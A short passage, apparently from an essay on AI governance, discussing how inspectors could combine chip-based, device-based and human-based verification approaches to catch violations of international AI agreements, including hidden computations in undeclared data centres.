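Inspectors could use other evidence to catch violations that a rate limit can't prevent. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent approaches to verification. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. If three approaches each missed a violation half the time, and their failures were unrelated, all three would miss it one time in eight.

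Combining approaches is especially useful against hidden computations that produce a short answer. A three-bit answer is almost impossible to find on a monitored link, but the computation behind it occupies accelerators that the owner has to account for, and some employees probably know about it. Several approaches could still fail together. If the owner runs the computation in an undeclared data centre, the inspectors will have no monitoring devices there and may have to rely on a whistleblower.
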